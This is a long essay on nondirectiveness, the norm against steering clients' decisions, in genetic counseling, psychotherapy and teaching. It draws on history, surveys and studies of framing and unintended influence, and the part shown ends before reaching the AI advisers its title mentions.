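# Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling, psychotherapy and teaching, and its lessons for AI advisers

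## Three professions that asked whether to share their own views

Nondirectiveness is the norm that a practitioner should support a client's own decision without steering it toward an outcome the practitioner has chosen. The word comes from psychotherapy, where the American psychologist Carl Rogers built a method around the idea in the early 1940s. Genetic counselors, who explain people's chances of developing or passing on an inherited condition, later made it their profession's standard. Schoolteachers face a similar problem, usually under other names, whenever a class discusses a political or moral dispute.

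Suppose both partners in a couple carry a gene variant for cystic fibrosis, a serious disease of the lungs and digestion, so each child they conceive has a one-in-four chance of having it. After the genetic counselor explains the figures and the options, the woman asks, "What would you do?" A man tells his therapist that he is thinking of leaving his wife and asks whether that would be wrong. The week after an election, a high-school student asks his teacher how she voted.

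These questions differ more than they seem to. The couple have a choice to make, and when they ask what the counselor would do, they are probably asking for help with it. The man wants a moral judgment, or perhaps permission. The boy has asked for a fact about his teacher, and may be too young to vote.

### Five possible answers

The counselor informs the couple if she explains the one-in-four figure, what the disease is like, and what a prenatal test can and can't detect. She discloses a view if she answers the woman's question directly by saying, "I think I would have the test." She makes a recommendation if she tells them to have it. She persuades if she tries to win their agreement by giving reasons and repeating them when the couple hesitate. Finally, she may steer them without saying so, for instance by describing hospital admissions at length and never mentioning adults with the disease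 who work and marry. In the broad sense, steering means moving a client toward an option by any means, intended or not, so it includes open recommendation and persuasion. The fifth act is hidden steering, which the counselor herself may not notice.

An adviser can easily do one of these without the others. The teacher who names her candidate discloses a view without recommending anything. A counselor who would refuse the test herself could still recommend it to a couple whose stated priorities favor it, without mentioning her own preference. The therapist could say nothing about the ethics of divorce and yet show more interest in complaints about the wife than in fond memories of her. A rule against disclosure wouldn't prevent that last case and might make it worse, since a client who doesn't know what the therapist thinks has no reason to be on guard.

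Context can also turn a disclosure into advice. "I would have the test" is literally a statement about the counselor, but a couple may hear it as a recommendation because it comes from an expert. Much of the argument for withholding views rests on the suspicion that clients will hear disclosures this way.

### The analyst as mirror, the therapist as catalyst

Psychotherapy's reluctance to answer personal questions goes back to Sigmund Freud's 1912 advice to physicians taking up psychoanalysis, which appears in English in his *Collected Papers* (1924). Freud expected young analysts to be tempted to talk about their own defects and conflicts, because one confidence ordinarily deserves another. He thought this would fail in analysis. The patient would reveal earlier what he already knew and had withheld from embarrassment, but he would get no closer to what was unconscious, and his deeper resistances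 would become harder to overcome. In severe cases the patient would become insatiable and find the analyst's mind more interesting than his own. The analyst's confidences also made it harder to loosen the transference, the feelings about earlier figures in their lives that patients redirect onto the analyst. Freud therefore advised the analyst to be "impenetrable to the patient" and, like a mirror, reflect only what the patient shows him.

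This rule is more about confessions than opinions. It plainly covers a therapist who tells the man, "I left my own wife and never regretted it," but less obviously covers one who says, "Yes, that would be wrong." The passage more relevant to that kind of answer is Freud's warning, a page later, against educative ambition. As treatment frees a patient's impulses, the analyst can point out new aims for them, and naturally wants to make something excellent of the person. Freud told analysts to hold back and be guided by the patient's capacities rather than their own wishes.

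In both passages, Freud objects that disclosure and moral ambition distort the treatment or ask too much of the patient. His argument is about consequences, not a patient's right to decide, and he based it on clinical experience. As Alain de Mijolla notes in *Recommendations to Physicians Practising Psychoanalysis*, an encyclopedia entry on the paper, Freud allowed that another physician might take a different position. He also accepted that therapists in institutions might mix some suggestion into the analysis to get quicker results, provided they knew that this was no longer true psychoanalysis.

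Rogers wanted therapists to give up much more. He recalled in *A Way of Being* that he wrote *Counseling and Psychotherapy*, the 1942 book that introduced the nondirective method, because he had become aware that he was thinking about and working with individuals in quite different ways. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) wrote that counselors should refrain from questioning, probing, blaming, interpreting, advising, suggesting, persuading and reassuring. Psychoanalysts did several of these daily. The counselor was to show that he understood and accepted the client's feelings, mainly by reflecting them back more clearly, and acceptance meant neither approval nor disapproval. If the man asked whether leaving would be wrong, the counselor would not give a verdict, but might say that the man seems afraid of being someone who breaks a promise.

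Rogers's reason for this restraint was his belief that most people, perhaps all, have forces within them that push toward growth. Under the right conditions, he held, these forces produce the change in therapy, and the therapist is only a catalyst. He believed clients could reach truer insights themselves than anyone could give them. He thought other schools of therapy only claimed to share this confidence, and compared them to a mother who trusts her adolescent son to run his own life as long as he takes the directions she approves of. Rogers called the client's capacity for growth a discovery and expected research to confirm it, but acknowledged that fellow professionals attacked this idea more vigorously than any other part of his approach.

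If Rogers was wrong about that capacity, even for only some clients, this argument for withholding advice weakens. His second principle, that the individual is basically responsible for himself and should keep that responsibility, can still hold when a client chooses badly. Rogers had little reason to consider the two separately, because he expected clients to choose well.

Rogers had his own view of what choosing well meant. He predicted that clients would move toward maturity, independence and a better fit with the social needs of others, and he trusted them to get there without guidance. He practiced nondirectiveness but not value neutrality, a stricter standard that means taking no moral position on the options.

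The nondirective method was difficult in practice when clients asked direct questions. Rogers quoted a young minister who had spent several months learning the method and found that it only looked simple. More practice did not seem to solve some of his problems, such as how to respond when a client doesn't know the next step and asks for a hint.

### The captive class

Rogers's ideas soon reached education. Morrow (1954), in *The Non-Directive Method in Counseling and Teaching*, told psychologists in Puerto Rico that the concepts in Rogers's 1942 book had appeared useful in the classroom as well as in therapy. But the worry about teachers' opinions comes from the position students are in and doesn't depend on any theory of growth.

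A client who dislikes a therapist's opinions can look for another therapist, but a student has to be in school, usually can't choose the teacher, and depends on her for grades. The student may never have heard a competent adult defend the opposing view. The teacher also addresses a whole class at once, with no colleague present to contradict her, and parents who sent their children to learn history may object if the children come home supporting a political party.

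The usual fear here is indoctrination, which on one common understanding means getting someone to hold a belief in a way that does not depend on the reasons for it. A student learns something if he comes to share his teacher's politics by weighing the arguments, but not if he adopts them to please her or because it never occurs to him that she could be mistaken, even if her politics are right. Answering "How did you vote?" can therefore look dangerous even when the answer recommends nothing, because students might adopt the teacher's view on her authority alone.

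Yet on the same account of indoctrination, a teacher who keeps her views to herself can still indoctrinate her students. If she conceals her vote and assigns readings from one side only, they are worse off than if she had told them how she voted and given them the best case for the other side. Some educators have responded with procedural neutrality, the rule that a teacher chairs a discussion without taking a side in it. This rule limits how she runs the lesson as well as how she answers the boy.

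### Counseling in the shadow of eugenics

The misuse of authority that genetic counselors feared had happened recently. Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, flourished in the United States from the early 1900s to the 1930s. According to Turner (2012) in *Will My Baby Be Normal?*, eugenicists believed that traits as varied as eye color, "feeble-mindedness" and criminality followed simple patterns of inheritance. They ran contests for the fittest families and promoted immigration restriction and compulsory sterilization laws. By the 1940s, racial prejudice, poor science and Nazi atrocities had damaged the movement's reputation, though many people still believed in its core idea.

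Because the field had a record of deciding who should reproduce, a couple told "I wouldn't have the child" by a geneticist could reasonably hear more than a private opinion and feel pressure the geneticist didn't intend. Geneticists wanted to avoid coercing people over reproduction, and wanted almost as much to avoid being accused of it.

Geneticist Sheldon Reed coined the term "genetic counseling" in 1947, the year he took over the Dight Institute for Human Genetics in Minnesota. According to Possehl's biography *Sheldon Clark Reed (1910-2003)*, he rejected "genetic hygiene", the term then popular in Europe, because it was close to Nazi ideas of a perfect race. Paul (1997), in *From Eugenics to Medical Genetics*, quotes his later explanation that he had in mind "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations." Reed held that eugenics served society at large, while counseling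 served the interests of individual families as they saw them. He also had a practical motive, as he predicted that people would have rejected genetic counseling if it had been presented as a form of eugenics, according to EBSCO's *Genetic counseling*.

Historians still argue about whether the new name marked a new aim. *The emergence of the “genetic counseling” profession* (2021), an article in *Bioethics*, presents the field as both embedded in the history of eugenics and a counteraction to it, with nondirectiveness and client autonomy among the values the profession defined from the 1960s on. Even this fairly favorable account describes practitioners in the 1940s and 1950s as rejecting eugenic practices while still supporting the goals of improving heredity and eliminating disease.

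Robert Resta, a genetic counselor who writes about his field's history, is harsher. In *My Generation Is More Ethical Than Your Generation*, published on The DNA Exchange, he calls the story of a clean break with eugenics a "mytho-story" that historians have long rejected, and notes that Reed joined the American Eugenics Society in 1956 and stayed for nearly two decades. Turner, drawing on Paul's work, notes that four of the first five presidents of the American Society of Human Genetics, founded in 1948, sat on the eugenics society's board. Through the 1950s many counselors openly discussed the eugenic potential of their work. In 1961 Reed and Nordlie, in *Genetic Counseling*, still thought it reasonable to assume that counseling had "some relationship to eugenics", though nobody knew exactly what it was.

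Part of the dispute is about when the history of genetic counseling begins. The historian Nathaniel Comfort describes the options in Genotopia's *Taking counsel*, his review of Alexandra Stern's history *Telling Genes*. A history that starts in 1969, with the first master's program in genetic counseling, leaves out eugenics. One that starts in 1910, when the Eugenics Record Office opened and its staff began advising people on their family traits, makes continuity the main theme. Stern chose to start in 1941 with the first heredity clinics, which were partly eugenics offices and partly something like modern counseling services. She found that Reed publicly took a liberal position on interracial marriage while advising on how well mixed-race children would fit into white adoptive families.

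The evidence for a break is strongest for counselors' methods. Early counselors generally declined to say whether a couple should have children, and Turner reports that couples often went ahead after hearing that their risk was above average. The evidence about counselors' goals points against a break. Membership of a society doesn't show what anyone said in a consultation, but Turner also finds counselors reassuring themselves that their work would gradually benefit the gene pool. A counselor can decline to recommend a choice and still hope for this benefit if he expects the facts to lead most couples to the choice he prefers. Whether he also steers them depends on how he presents the facts.

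Scholars disagree about whether these geneticists got their restraint from Rogers. Stern infers that Lee Dice, who founded the Michigan heredity clinic, and others borrowed from him directly. Comfort finds her evidence circumstantial, and Turner thinks the geneticists may have arrived at a similar technique by trying to avoid charges of coercion or social engineering. Stillwell (2013), in *Interpreting the Genetic Revolution*, argues that nondirectiveness distanced counselors from both the traditional doctor-patient relationship and their eugenic origins.

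According to Stern, the word "nondirectiveness" entered the vocabulary of genetic counseling only in the 1980s, some forty years after the first clinics opened. In *Nondirectiveness and genetic counseling*, Wolff and Jung (1995) saw no sign that human geneticists had kept up with how client-centered therapists had developed the concept since Rogers introduced it. They suggested that one reason might be that geneticists had a latent need to defend themselves against accusations of eugenics.

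## What nondirectiveness means in genetic counseling

Genetic counselors who accept nondirectiveness still disagree about what it requires. On the narrow definition, a counselor gives the client accurate facts and withholds her own opinions. On the broad definition, she must also actively help the client reason and decide, while leaving the outcome to the client.

Suppose the couple who both carry a cystic fibrosis variant tell the counselor that they want above all to avoid having a seriously ill child, and then turn down every test she describes. A counselor who follows the narrow definition of nondirectiveness makes sure they have understood the facts and accepts their answer. A counselor who follows the broad definition, and would also call herself nondirective, tells them that their choice doesn't seem to fit what they said they wanted and asks them about it.

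### Freedom from interference or a claim to assistance

In *The principle of nondirectiveness in genetic counseling* (2022), the bioethicist Weronika Chańska connects these definitions to two models of the counselor's job. She links the narrow definition to the "decision-making model", in which the counselor is an educator. The counselor knows how a disorder is inherited and how likely it is to recur, and these facts are the same for every client. But only the client knows what she wants from life or how much she fears illness in a child. A counselor who recommends an option is therefore guessing at much of what the decision depends on. Nor can the counselor easily criticize the choice afterward, because a decision that looks irrational may make sense given values the counselor doesn't know about.

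In this model, autonomy means freedom from interference. The client has a right not to be pushed, and the counselor respects that right by leaving out her own convictions when she presents the facts.

Supporters of the "counseling model", which borrows from psychotherapy, think that the counselor's opinions aren't the only obstacle to a client's autonomy. People often learn about a genetic risk under stress and may have little time to decide about a pregnancy. Many convert a probability into "good" or "bad" and stop thinking about the number. Some are so fearful or indecisive that they avoid choosing. If autonomy means making a decision that is really one's own, panic can damage it as much as a domineering doctor can. On this view, autonomy entitles clients to help, and a counselor who only recites the figures hasn't provided it.

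It is less clear how far this assistance may go. Chańska describes one version, the philosopher Mary White's dialogue model, in which counselor and client exchange views and the counselor may challenge a choice that seems irrational or ethically doubtful. *The role of beneficence in clinical genetics* argues similarly that counselors should sometimes try to persuade clients to reconsider, and that this is consistent with nondirective counseling because the client keeps the authority to decide. Under the narrow definition, such persuasion is close to a clear violation of nondirectiveness.

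If the choice seems irrational to the counselor because the couple have misunderstood the risk, she corrects a mistake. But if it seems irrational because they mind the disease less than she does, she may replace their values with her own while believing that she is only improving their reasoning. The broad definition needs a way to distinguish these cases. According to Chańska, its supporters haven't defined a good decision process directly and have spent more effort criticizing the rival model.

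The psychologist Seymour Kessler doubted that directive and nondirective counseling differed as sharply as people assumed. In *Psychological aspects of genetic counseling. VII. Thoughts on directiveness* (1992), he treated both as strategies of persuasion and saw a need for both. He wrote that directive counselors try to influence what the client does, while nondirective counselors try to influence how the client thinks.

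In a 1997 paper, Kessler went further and distinguished directiveness from giving advice. He argued that counseling is directive when it is coercive, meaning that it uses pressure or deception that undermines the client's ability to decide for herself. A counselor could therefore give advice without being directive. Not everyone in the field uses the word this way. Scott and colleagues more recently described directive communication as offering advice and guiding someone toward a preferred decision, and they cited Kessler's paper as one of their two sources.

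### Four uses of one word

Some of these disputes are about values, but others arise because people use "nondirectiveness" to mean different things. Chańska sorts the uses into four groups, following the genetic counselor Barbara Biesecker.

In its most familiar sense, "nondirectiveness" refers to the main goal of counseling, which is for the client to reach her own decision. The narrow and broad definitions differ on how counselors should serve that goal.

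Some writers use "nondirectiveness" to mean a policy of arranging any genetic test that an informed client asks for, whatever the counselor thinks of its benefits. Under this policy, a counselor would have to arrange a prenatal test for a couple who want to know the sex of the fetus so that they can abort a girl. Professional bodies widely reject testing for that purpose. Chańska thinks this use of the word is a mistake, because every branch of medicine has to decide which services to refuse, and the question isn't specific to nondirectiveness.

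Researchers who study recorded sessions often use "nondirectiveness" to mean a style of communication. They count the counselor's prescriptive statements and call a session directive if it contains many. Chańska objects that the count lumps together suggestions, advice and instructions, and leaves out what the counselor intended and whether the client's decision changed. Such a count would also miss hidden steering.

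Finally, the word can refer to Rogers's theory of counseling. Genetic counselors often say their approach comes from his, but Chańska finds that their models differ from it on what makes a decision good. In the decision-making model, a good decision is an informed one. In the counseling model, it is a rational one, so the counselor tries to calm emotions that might distort it. Rogers thought emotions showed clients who they really were, and that clients who could reach those emotions would know what to do. A counselor following the counseling model would help a frightened woman set her fear aside, whereas Rogers would have wanted to hear more about it.

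Chańska adds that genetic counselors assume the professional knows what is good for the client and chooses not to say it, while Rogers believed that the professional doesn't know. This seems to conflict with her own account of the decision-making model, whose supporters say the counselor should stay silent because the counselor doesn't know the client's values. Her description fits the counseling model better, though even in that model the counselor claims to know only what sound reasoning looks like.

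She is more persuasive when she argues that nondirectiveness has been confused with value neutrality. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained in 1993 that most writers took nondirectiveness to mean that a counselor must regard every choice as morally acceptable. He thought that the word instead named a technique for communicating well, and that some choices are immoral. One can accept the distinction without sharing his moral judgments. A counselor can believe that aborting a fetus because of its sex is wrong and still not intend to guide the client's decision.

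The clinical geneticist Angus Clarke has warned about how the same confusion affects patients. His definition, which Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024) quote in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, rules out guiding patients to an outcome that the counselor or the genetics service has fixed in advance, but it does not require the counselor to be detached. Clarke thinks that a counselor may aim at neutrality to avoid pressuring patients, who may then find her indifferent and feel abandoned.

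### Agreement on the word

Surveys have found strong support for nondirectiveness. For *Attitudes of genetic counselors*, Wertz and Fletcher (1988) sent questionnaires to 1,053 medical geneticists in 18 nations, and 677 replied. Between 92% and 94% of respondents considered nondirective approaches appropriate, and their views resembled those of 205 American genetic counselors in an earlier survey.

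Survey respondents can easily call an approach appropriate. Rogers remarked in 1942 that all counselors tend to think of themselves as nondirective, a line Wolff and Jung quoted at the start of their paper. In 1994–96, Wertz and Fletcher ran a larger survey, based mostly on case descriptions, that 2,903 geneticists in 37 nations answered. In *Results of a 37-Nation Survey of Geneticists' Ethical Views*, Wertz (2000) concluded that the nondirective counseling professionals support in North America and the United Kingdom was "an aberration from practice in most of the world."

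Most respondents outside English-speaking nations and parts of Western Europe would purposely slant the information they give after a prenatal diagnosis, to encourage parents to end or continue the pregnancy without openly suggesting it. For cystic fibrosis, Down syndrome and several other conditions, more of them would slant it toward abortion than away. The wider range of countries may partly explain the contrast with 1988. A geneticist can also approve of nondirectiveness in general and still describe cystic fibrosis to a couple as worse than it is.

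A geneticist who never states an opinion but gives inaccurate facts meets only half of the narrow definition of nondirectiveness. Wertz thought it was more ethical for counselors to be directive openly than covertly.

In a smaller survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, Chańska and Grunt-Mejer (2022) questioned 35 clinical geneticists in Poland, about 31% of the specialty in the country. Twenty-five of them (71.4%) called nondirectiveness very important and nine called it important. Thirty-one wrote their own definitions, and these mostly matched the narrow definition. Twenty-one mentioned giving full and true information, and the same number mentioned having no influence on the patient's decision. Only two mentioned supporting the patient as she decides.

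The researchers then listed six things a geneticist might do and asked which were directive. No item got a unanimous vote.

| What the geneticist does | Respondents who called it directive (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Tells the patient that she should not end the pregnancy | 30 (85.7%) |
| Responds to "What would you do if you were in my position, doctor?" | 27 (77.1%) |
| Tells the patient to take a genetic test | 26 (74.3%) |
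| Does not disclose some information | 25 (71.4%) |
| Gives overly optimistic diagnostic information | 23 (65.7%) |
| Gives overly pessimistic diagnostic information | 23 (65.7%) |

Five respondents did not count telling a woman not to have an abortion as directive, which is hard to justify under any definition of the term. The figures for distorted information are easier to explain. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer treat these items as conscious manipulation, but the wording leaves open whether the geneticist knows the information is too rosy or too bleak. Some respondents may have pictured an honest error, or thought of distortion as bad medicine rather than a breach of nondirectiveness. Even so, geneticists who put true information at the center of their definitions were less likely to object to distorting it than to answering a personal question.

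Twenty-two of the 35 could also think of situations in which a geneticist should be directive, most often because the patient's decision might harm her or her relatives. When asked who should decide whether a fetal malformation was severe enough for a legal abortion, 19 chose a special committee, and one thought the pregnant woman's opinion was sufficient. Polish law at the time required a medical certificate for an abortion on these grounds, which probably shaped the answers. Only eight thought a woman's request was a sufficient reason to refer her for an invasive prenatal test, so few of these geneticists understood nondirectiveness as testing on demand.

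Respondents' general statements were a poor guide to what they said they would do in a particular case. Nine said that women who would never end a pregnancy shouldn't have invasive tests, which carry a risk of miscarriage. The questionnaire later described a 42-year-old woman who would never end a pregnancy, whose first child had Down syndrome and who wanted to know about the second. Eight of the nine answered this question too, and seven of them said they would refer her. This is a reason to be cautious about all the survey figures, including the high ones from 1988.

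### What practitioners say when they explain themselves

In 2020 and 2021, Eichinger and colleagues interviewed 20 medical geneticists, ten in Germany and ten in Switzerland. The law in both countries requires nondirective counseling for prenatal tests, for tests that look for a disease before symptoms appear, and for tests related to family planning. The interviews were about genome sequencing in children and included no planned question on nondirectiveness, but 18 of the 20 geneticists discussed it in detail.

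The interviewees used the word "nondirectiveness" for quite different practices. One German geneticist tried to use as few value-laden words as possible and then left the decision to the family. A Swiss colleague challenged people who said no, to make sure they had thought about the consequences. Another Swiss geneticist denied giving recommendations but described reaching "a shared conclusion" with the patient, which sounds more like shared decision-making, in which practitioner and client decide together. Other interviewees gave their opinion when patients asked for it.

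Geneticists at the far end thought nondirectiveness allowed them to recommend an action, and even steer parents toward the right decision, as long as they didn't command it. One described "offering" a test and avoiding the word "indicated", because patients would take it to mean they had to have the test. The same geneticist admitted that the offer was sometimes a bit stronger. Under the narrow definition, this geneticist was being directive despite the careful wording.

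Twenty volunteers can't show how common each interpretation is, and people interested in ethics may have been more likely to take part. But the range of interpretations matters in countries where the law requires nondirectiveness. One geneticist could withhold every opinion and another could press for a particular test, and both could believe they had met the legal requirement.

In Australia, where genetic counselors form a separate profession, they more clearly accept the broad definition. For *Personal values, professional responsibilities and non-invasive prenatal testing*, Warton and Vears (2026) interviewed 23 counselors, who saw their main duty as facilitating decisions. This included giving information, supporting the decision process and helping patients navigate the health system. Some also thought they should challenge a patient whose choice seemed to conflict with her stated values.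 One said that counselors sometimes have to accept being unpopular with the patient by the end of the conversation.

Several counselors felt uneasy when patients ended pregnancies over conditions the counselors considered mild, such as triple X syndrome, in which a girl has an extra X chromosome. Most said this unease didn't affect their professional recommendations, and those who had felt it stressed that the decision belonged to the patient. They were trying to be nondirective without being value-neutral, which Caplan's distinction allows, but interviews can't establish how well they kept their feelings from affecting their counseling.

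### "What would you do?"

The definitions differ on how a counselor should respond when a client asks, "What would you do?" Under the narrow definition, she should not answer. Under the broad one, she should find out what the client needs, but the definition doesn't settle whether an answer would help. Under Kessler's 1997 standard, she may answer as long as she doesn't pressure or deceive the client.

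Most of the Polish geneticists took the narrow view, with 27 of 35 counting a response to the question as directive. Four of the eight men and four of the 27 women (14.8%) did not, but these numbers are too small to say much about a difference between men and women. The item was also vague about what the geneticist says, so a response could be "I would have the test" or "What makes you ask?"

When parents ask, one German geneticist interviewed in Eichinger's study tells them what he or she would probably decide. The geneticist adds that this may not be the best decision for them, and that someone who has never been in their situation can't be sure of choosing the same way. "I don't understand being non-directive as locking arms and not telling," the geneticist said. The explanation takes about five minutes, which nobody pays for. Another participant volunteers an opinion at once, reasoning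 that most parents will read one into the consultation anyway, and that a stated opinion can at least be put in context.

In these answers, the geneticists disclose a view but try to keep it from becoming a recommendation. The answers seem compatible with Clarke's definition, because a counselor who tells parents that her own choice may be wrong for them isn't obviously guiding them to a fixed outcome. The interviews don't establish whether parents remember the qualification as well as the opinion.

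American and Canadian counselors rarely go this far. In *Genetic counselor and proxy patient perceptions of genetic counselor responses*, Greve, McCarthy Veach and colleagues (2019) surveyed 147 counselors, and only seven said they were likely to share personal opinions with patients. About 92% said they were likely to share professional experiences, such as what other patients had thought about.

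The study's main purpose was to compare replies to the question "What would you do if you were me?" Greve and colleagues invented a patient, Katie, who asks her counselor this when she is 16 weeks pregnant and hesitating over amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus that carries some risk of miscarriage. The counselors, along with 201 women recruited online to stand in for patients, rated possible replies from 1 (unskillful) to 6 (skillful). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to rate either replies that disclosed something or replies that didn't.

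Among the replies without disclosure, both groups gave the highest rating, about 5, to one that called the decision tough and proposed talking through the issues on Katie's mind. A reply in which the counselor said only that the question was difficult and she couldn't say what she would do scored 1.79 with counselors and 2.10 with the women. How skillful a refusal seemed therefore depended on what the counselor offered instead of an answer.

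The two best-rated disclosures begin as answers to Katie's question but don't tell her whether the counselor would have the test. In one, the counselor says she would do exactly what Katie is doing and think about the reasons on each side. In the other, she says she would weigh how much she wanted to know against the risks of the procedure, and then do whatever made her most comfortable. Ratings of single sentences by people imagining a consultation are weak evidence about real patients, but these examples show that "self-disclosure" can include replies that reveal no view on the choice.

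Mariya Al Hinai, who leads a genetic counseling clinic in Oman, argues that strict nondirectiveness can feel to her clients like a lack of support. In *Rethinking Nondirectiveness*, published in the US National Society of Genetic Counselors' *NSGC Perspectives*, she writes that they often decide with their families, trust clinicians to guide them, and look to religious authorities on what is permissible. She proposes a "guided nondirective approach", in which the counselor asks clients how much guidance they want and may share a professional perspective if invited. The guidance should rest on the client's values and priorities, not the counselor's.

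One of the replies to Katie comes close to this. In it, the counselor says she isn't sure but, based on everything Katie has told her, she would go ahead with the amniocentesis if she were Katie. The women rated this reply 3.40, just below the middle of the scale, while the counselors rated it 1.59.

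## Whether a practitioner can avoid influencing the decision

A counselor can decline to tell Katie whether she would have the amniocentesis herself. But by the time a patient like Katie asks, her counselor has usually explained what the test detects and how often it causes a miscarriage. The counselor had to choose what to include in that explanation, what order to put it in and how to word it. Critics argue that these choices already influence the patient, so no counselor can follow a norm against influence. Some practitioners agree, including several of the German and Swiss geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed.

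The argument runs as follows:

1. A practitioner has to select, order and word the information she gives.
2. These choices affect what clients decide.
3. No way of making these choices is free of values.
4. Therefore, a practitioner who withholds her opinion still influences the decision.

Practitioners have to choose what to tell clients, because nobody can fit everything doctors know about cystic fibrosis into one consultation. Whether these choices affect decisions is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from client to client. For example, a couple who would never end a pregnancy might refuse a prenatal test no matter what the counselor told them first.

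The conclusion follows from the other two premises without the one about values. Suppose a counselor wrote each fact on a card, shuffled the cards and read them out in that order. The order could still affect the couple's decision, even though it reflected nothing she thought about abortion. The premise about values adds that the influence reflects the practitioner's values, but a practitioner can act on a value that doesn't favor any of the options. The counselor with the cards believes that couples should hear every fact, and this belief gives her no reason to prefer that they have the test.

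It is also unclear what an uninfluenced decision would be. The couple may not have known their risk before they met the counselor, and she tells them the one-in-four figure so that it can affect what they do. Influence must therefore be objectionable only when it sways the couple in some way other than helping them see what the facts mean for the things they care about.

### Which facts, and in which words

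Some of the clearest examples of selection come from counseling couples whose child has a serious condition caused by a new mutation, one that tests don't find in either parent. For *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* (2024), Kay, Wells and colleagues interviewed 14 medical geneticists and six genetic counselors in the UK about what they tell such couples. The usual answer is that the chance of having another affected child is 1% to 2%.

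The 1% to 2% figure is a correct average, but it doesn't describe any particular couple. In most cases the mutation arose in a single egg or sperm, and the risk to another child is negligible. In about a tenth of families, one parent carries the mutation in some cells but not others, and the risk can be as high as 50%. Kay and colleagues point out that some couples don't find the average reassuring and may give up on having more children or ask for an invasive test. With a new method of analyzing samples from both parents and the child, counselors could tell about two-thirds of couples that their risk is below 0.1%. Whichever figure a counselor gives could affect whether a couple has another baby.

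Practitioners also leave things out to be kind. About 80% of new mutations arise in the production of sperm, so the father is the more likely source, especially if he is older. One of the geneticists knew this, but said that practitioners had generally told couples the mutation could have come from the ovaries or the testes, to avoid attributing blame. That is true, but it leaves out which source is more likely. Another interviewee thought it paternalistic to avoid the new analysis for fear that a result would make people anxious. These two practitioners weigh guilt and knowledge differently, and genetics can't settle which of them is right, but neither is trying to steer couples toward or away from having another child.

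After a counselor has chosen her facts, she still has to word them. The couple who both carry a cystic fibrosis variant have a 25% chance of an affected child and a 75% chance of an unaffected child in each pregnancy. If they plan two children, the chance that at least one will have the disease is about 44% (1 − 0.75²). All three figures accurately describe the same inheritance, but a couple who hear only "75% unaffected" may leave in a different mood from one who hear only "44%".

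Small risks give the counselor even more room to influence the decision. If some factor raises the risk of a condition from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, she can truthfully say either that it doubles the risk or that it lowers the chance of avoiding the condition from 99.9% to 99.8%. Someone who wanted to frighten the couple would say that the risk doubles.

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the first. Another group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, and only 22% preferred the first, in which 400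 people would die.

The participants answered a question about an imaginary epidemic, with nothing at stake and no one to ask. A couple with weeks to think may work out for themselves that a 25% risk means a 75% chance of avoiding the condition. A counselor can also give them both figures, which should remove much of the slant. She still has to mention one first, but the order probably matters less than leaving one out would.

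### Tone, gesture and murmurs of approval

A counselor who reads out balanced figures may still reveal her opinion without knowing it, for example by frowning when a couple say they don't want the test. The classic demonstration of such unintended cues involved a horse, Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped giving right answers when the questioner didn't know the answer. A counselor usually knows what she thinks about the test, so she can't rely on ignorance to keep her from giving cues.

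In selective reinforcement, a practitioner responds more warmly to certain kinds of statements, and the client then makes more of them. For *The Reinforcing Effect of Two Spoken Sounds on the Frequency of Two Responses* (1955), Joel Greenspoon asked people to say whatever words came to mind and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun, and they began to say more plural nouns. *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* recounts that critics soon used such experiments to argue that Rogerian therapists were directing their clients too.

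Influencing how often people say plural nouns is very different from influencing whether someone leaves his wife. The same article calls the aims of these studies somewhat naïve in hindsight, because experimenters often decided in advance what would count as a reinforcer, regardless of who gave it, who received it and in what setting. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner counted something as a reinforcer only if it changed the behavior, and a murmur that encourages one client might irritate another.

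Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, looked for selective reinforcement in Rogers's own sessions. Rogers and his colleagues had been the first to use audio recordings to find out what happens in therapy, according to the chapter *Client-Centered Therapy* (Bozarth, Zimring and Tausch, 2002). Truax's *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966) used recordings of one long, successful case. Clinical psychologists rated excerpts for the empathy, warmth and directiveness of Rogers's responses, and for nine kinds of client behavior. If Rogers accepted everything his client said equally, as his theory required, the ratings of his responses shouldn't have depended on what the client had just said.

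Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine kinds of behavior. For instance, he responded more favorably when the client showed insight or talked in a style closer to his own. Over the course of the therapy, the client changed in the direction Truax predicted on four of those five, and stayed about the same on three of the other four.

This is good evidence that Rogers's acceptance varied more than he intended, at least with this client, but weaker evidence that his responses changed the client. Someone who is getting better will probably show more insight anyway, and Rogers may have warmed to the improvement without causing it. Truax studied only one client and one therapist, so his result can't show how common the pattern was, even in Rogers's own practice.

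### Whether clients take on their therapists' values

If therapists reward some statements more than others, their clients' values may move closer to their own during treatment, which researchers call value convergence. David Rosenthal (1955), in *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy*, measured the moral values of 12 patients and their therapists on matters such as sex, aggression and authority. The patients who improved most had moved toward their therapists' values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away.

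Twelve patients is a very small sample, and the pattern has explanations other than influence. Depression or anxiety may distort what people say about sex and authority. As patients recover, their answers may come to resemble those of people who aren't ill, including most therapists. Patients would then seem to converge on their therapists' values even if no therapist had influenced them.

Welkowitz, Cohen and Ortmeyer (1967) found that therapists didn't all share one set of values, and that clients were closer in values to their own therapists than to therapists paired with them at random. General recovery wouldn't produce that result, but it might occur if clients had chosen or been drawn to therapists with similar values from the start. The clients whom therapists rated as most improved were also the closest to them in values, but a therapist may well think that a client who has come to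 agree with her is doing better.

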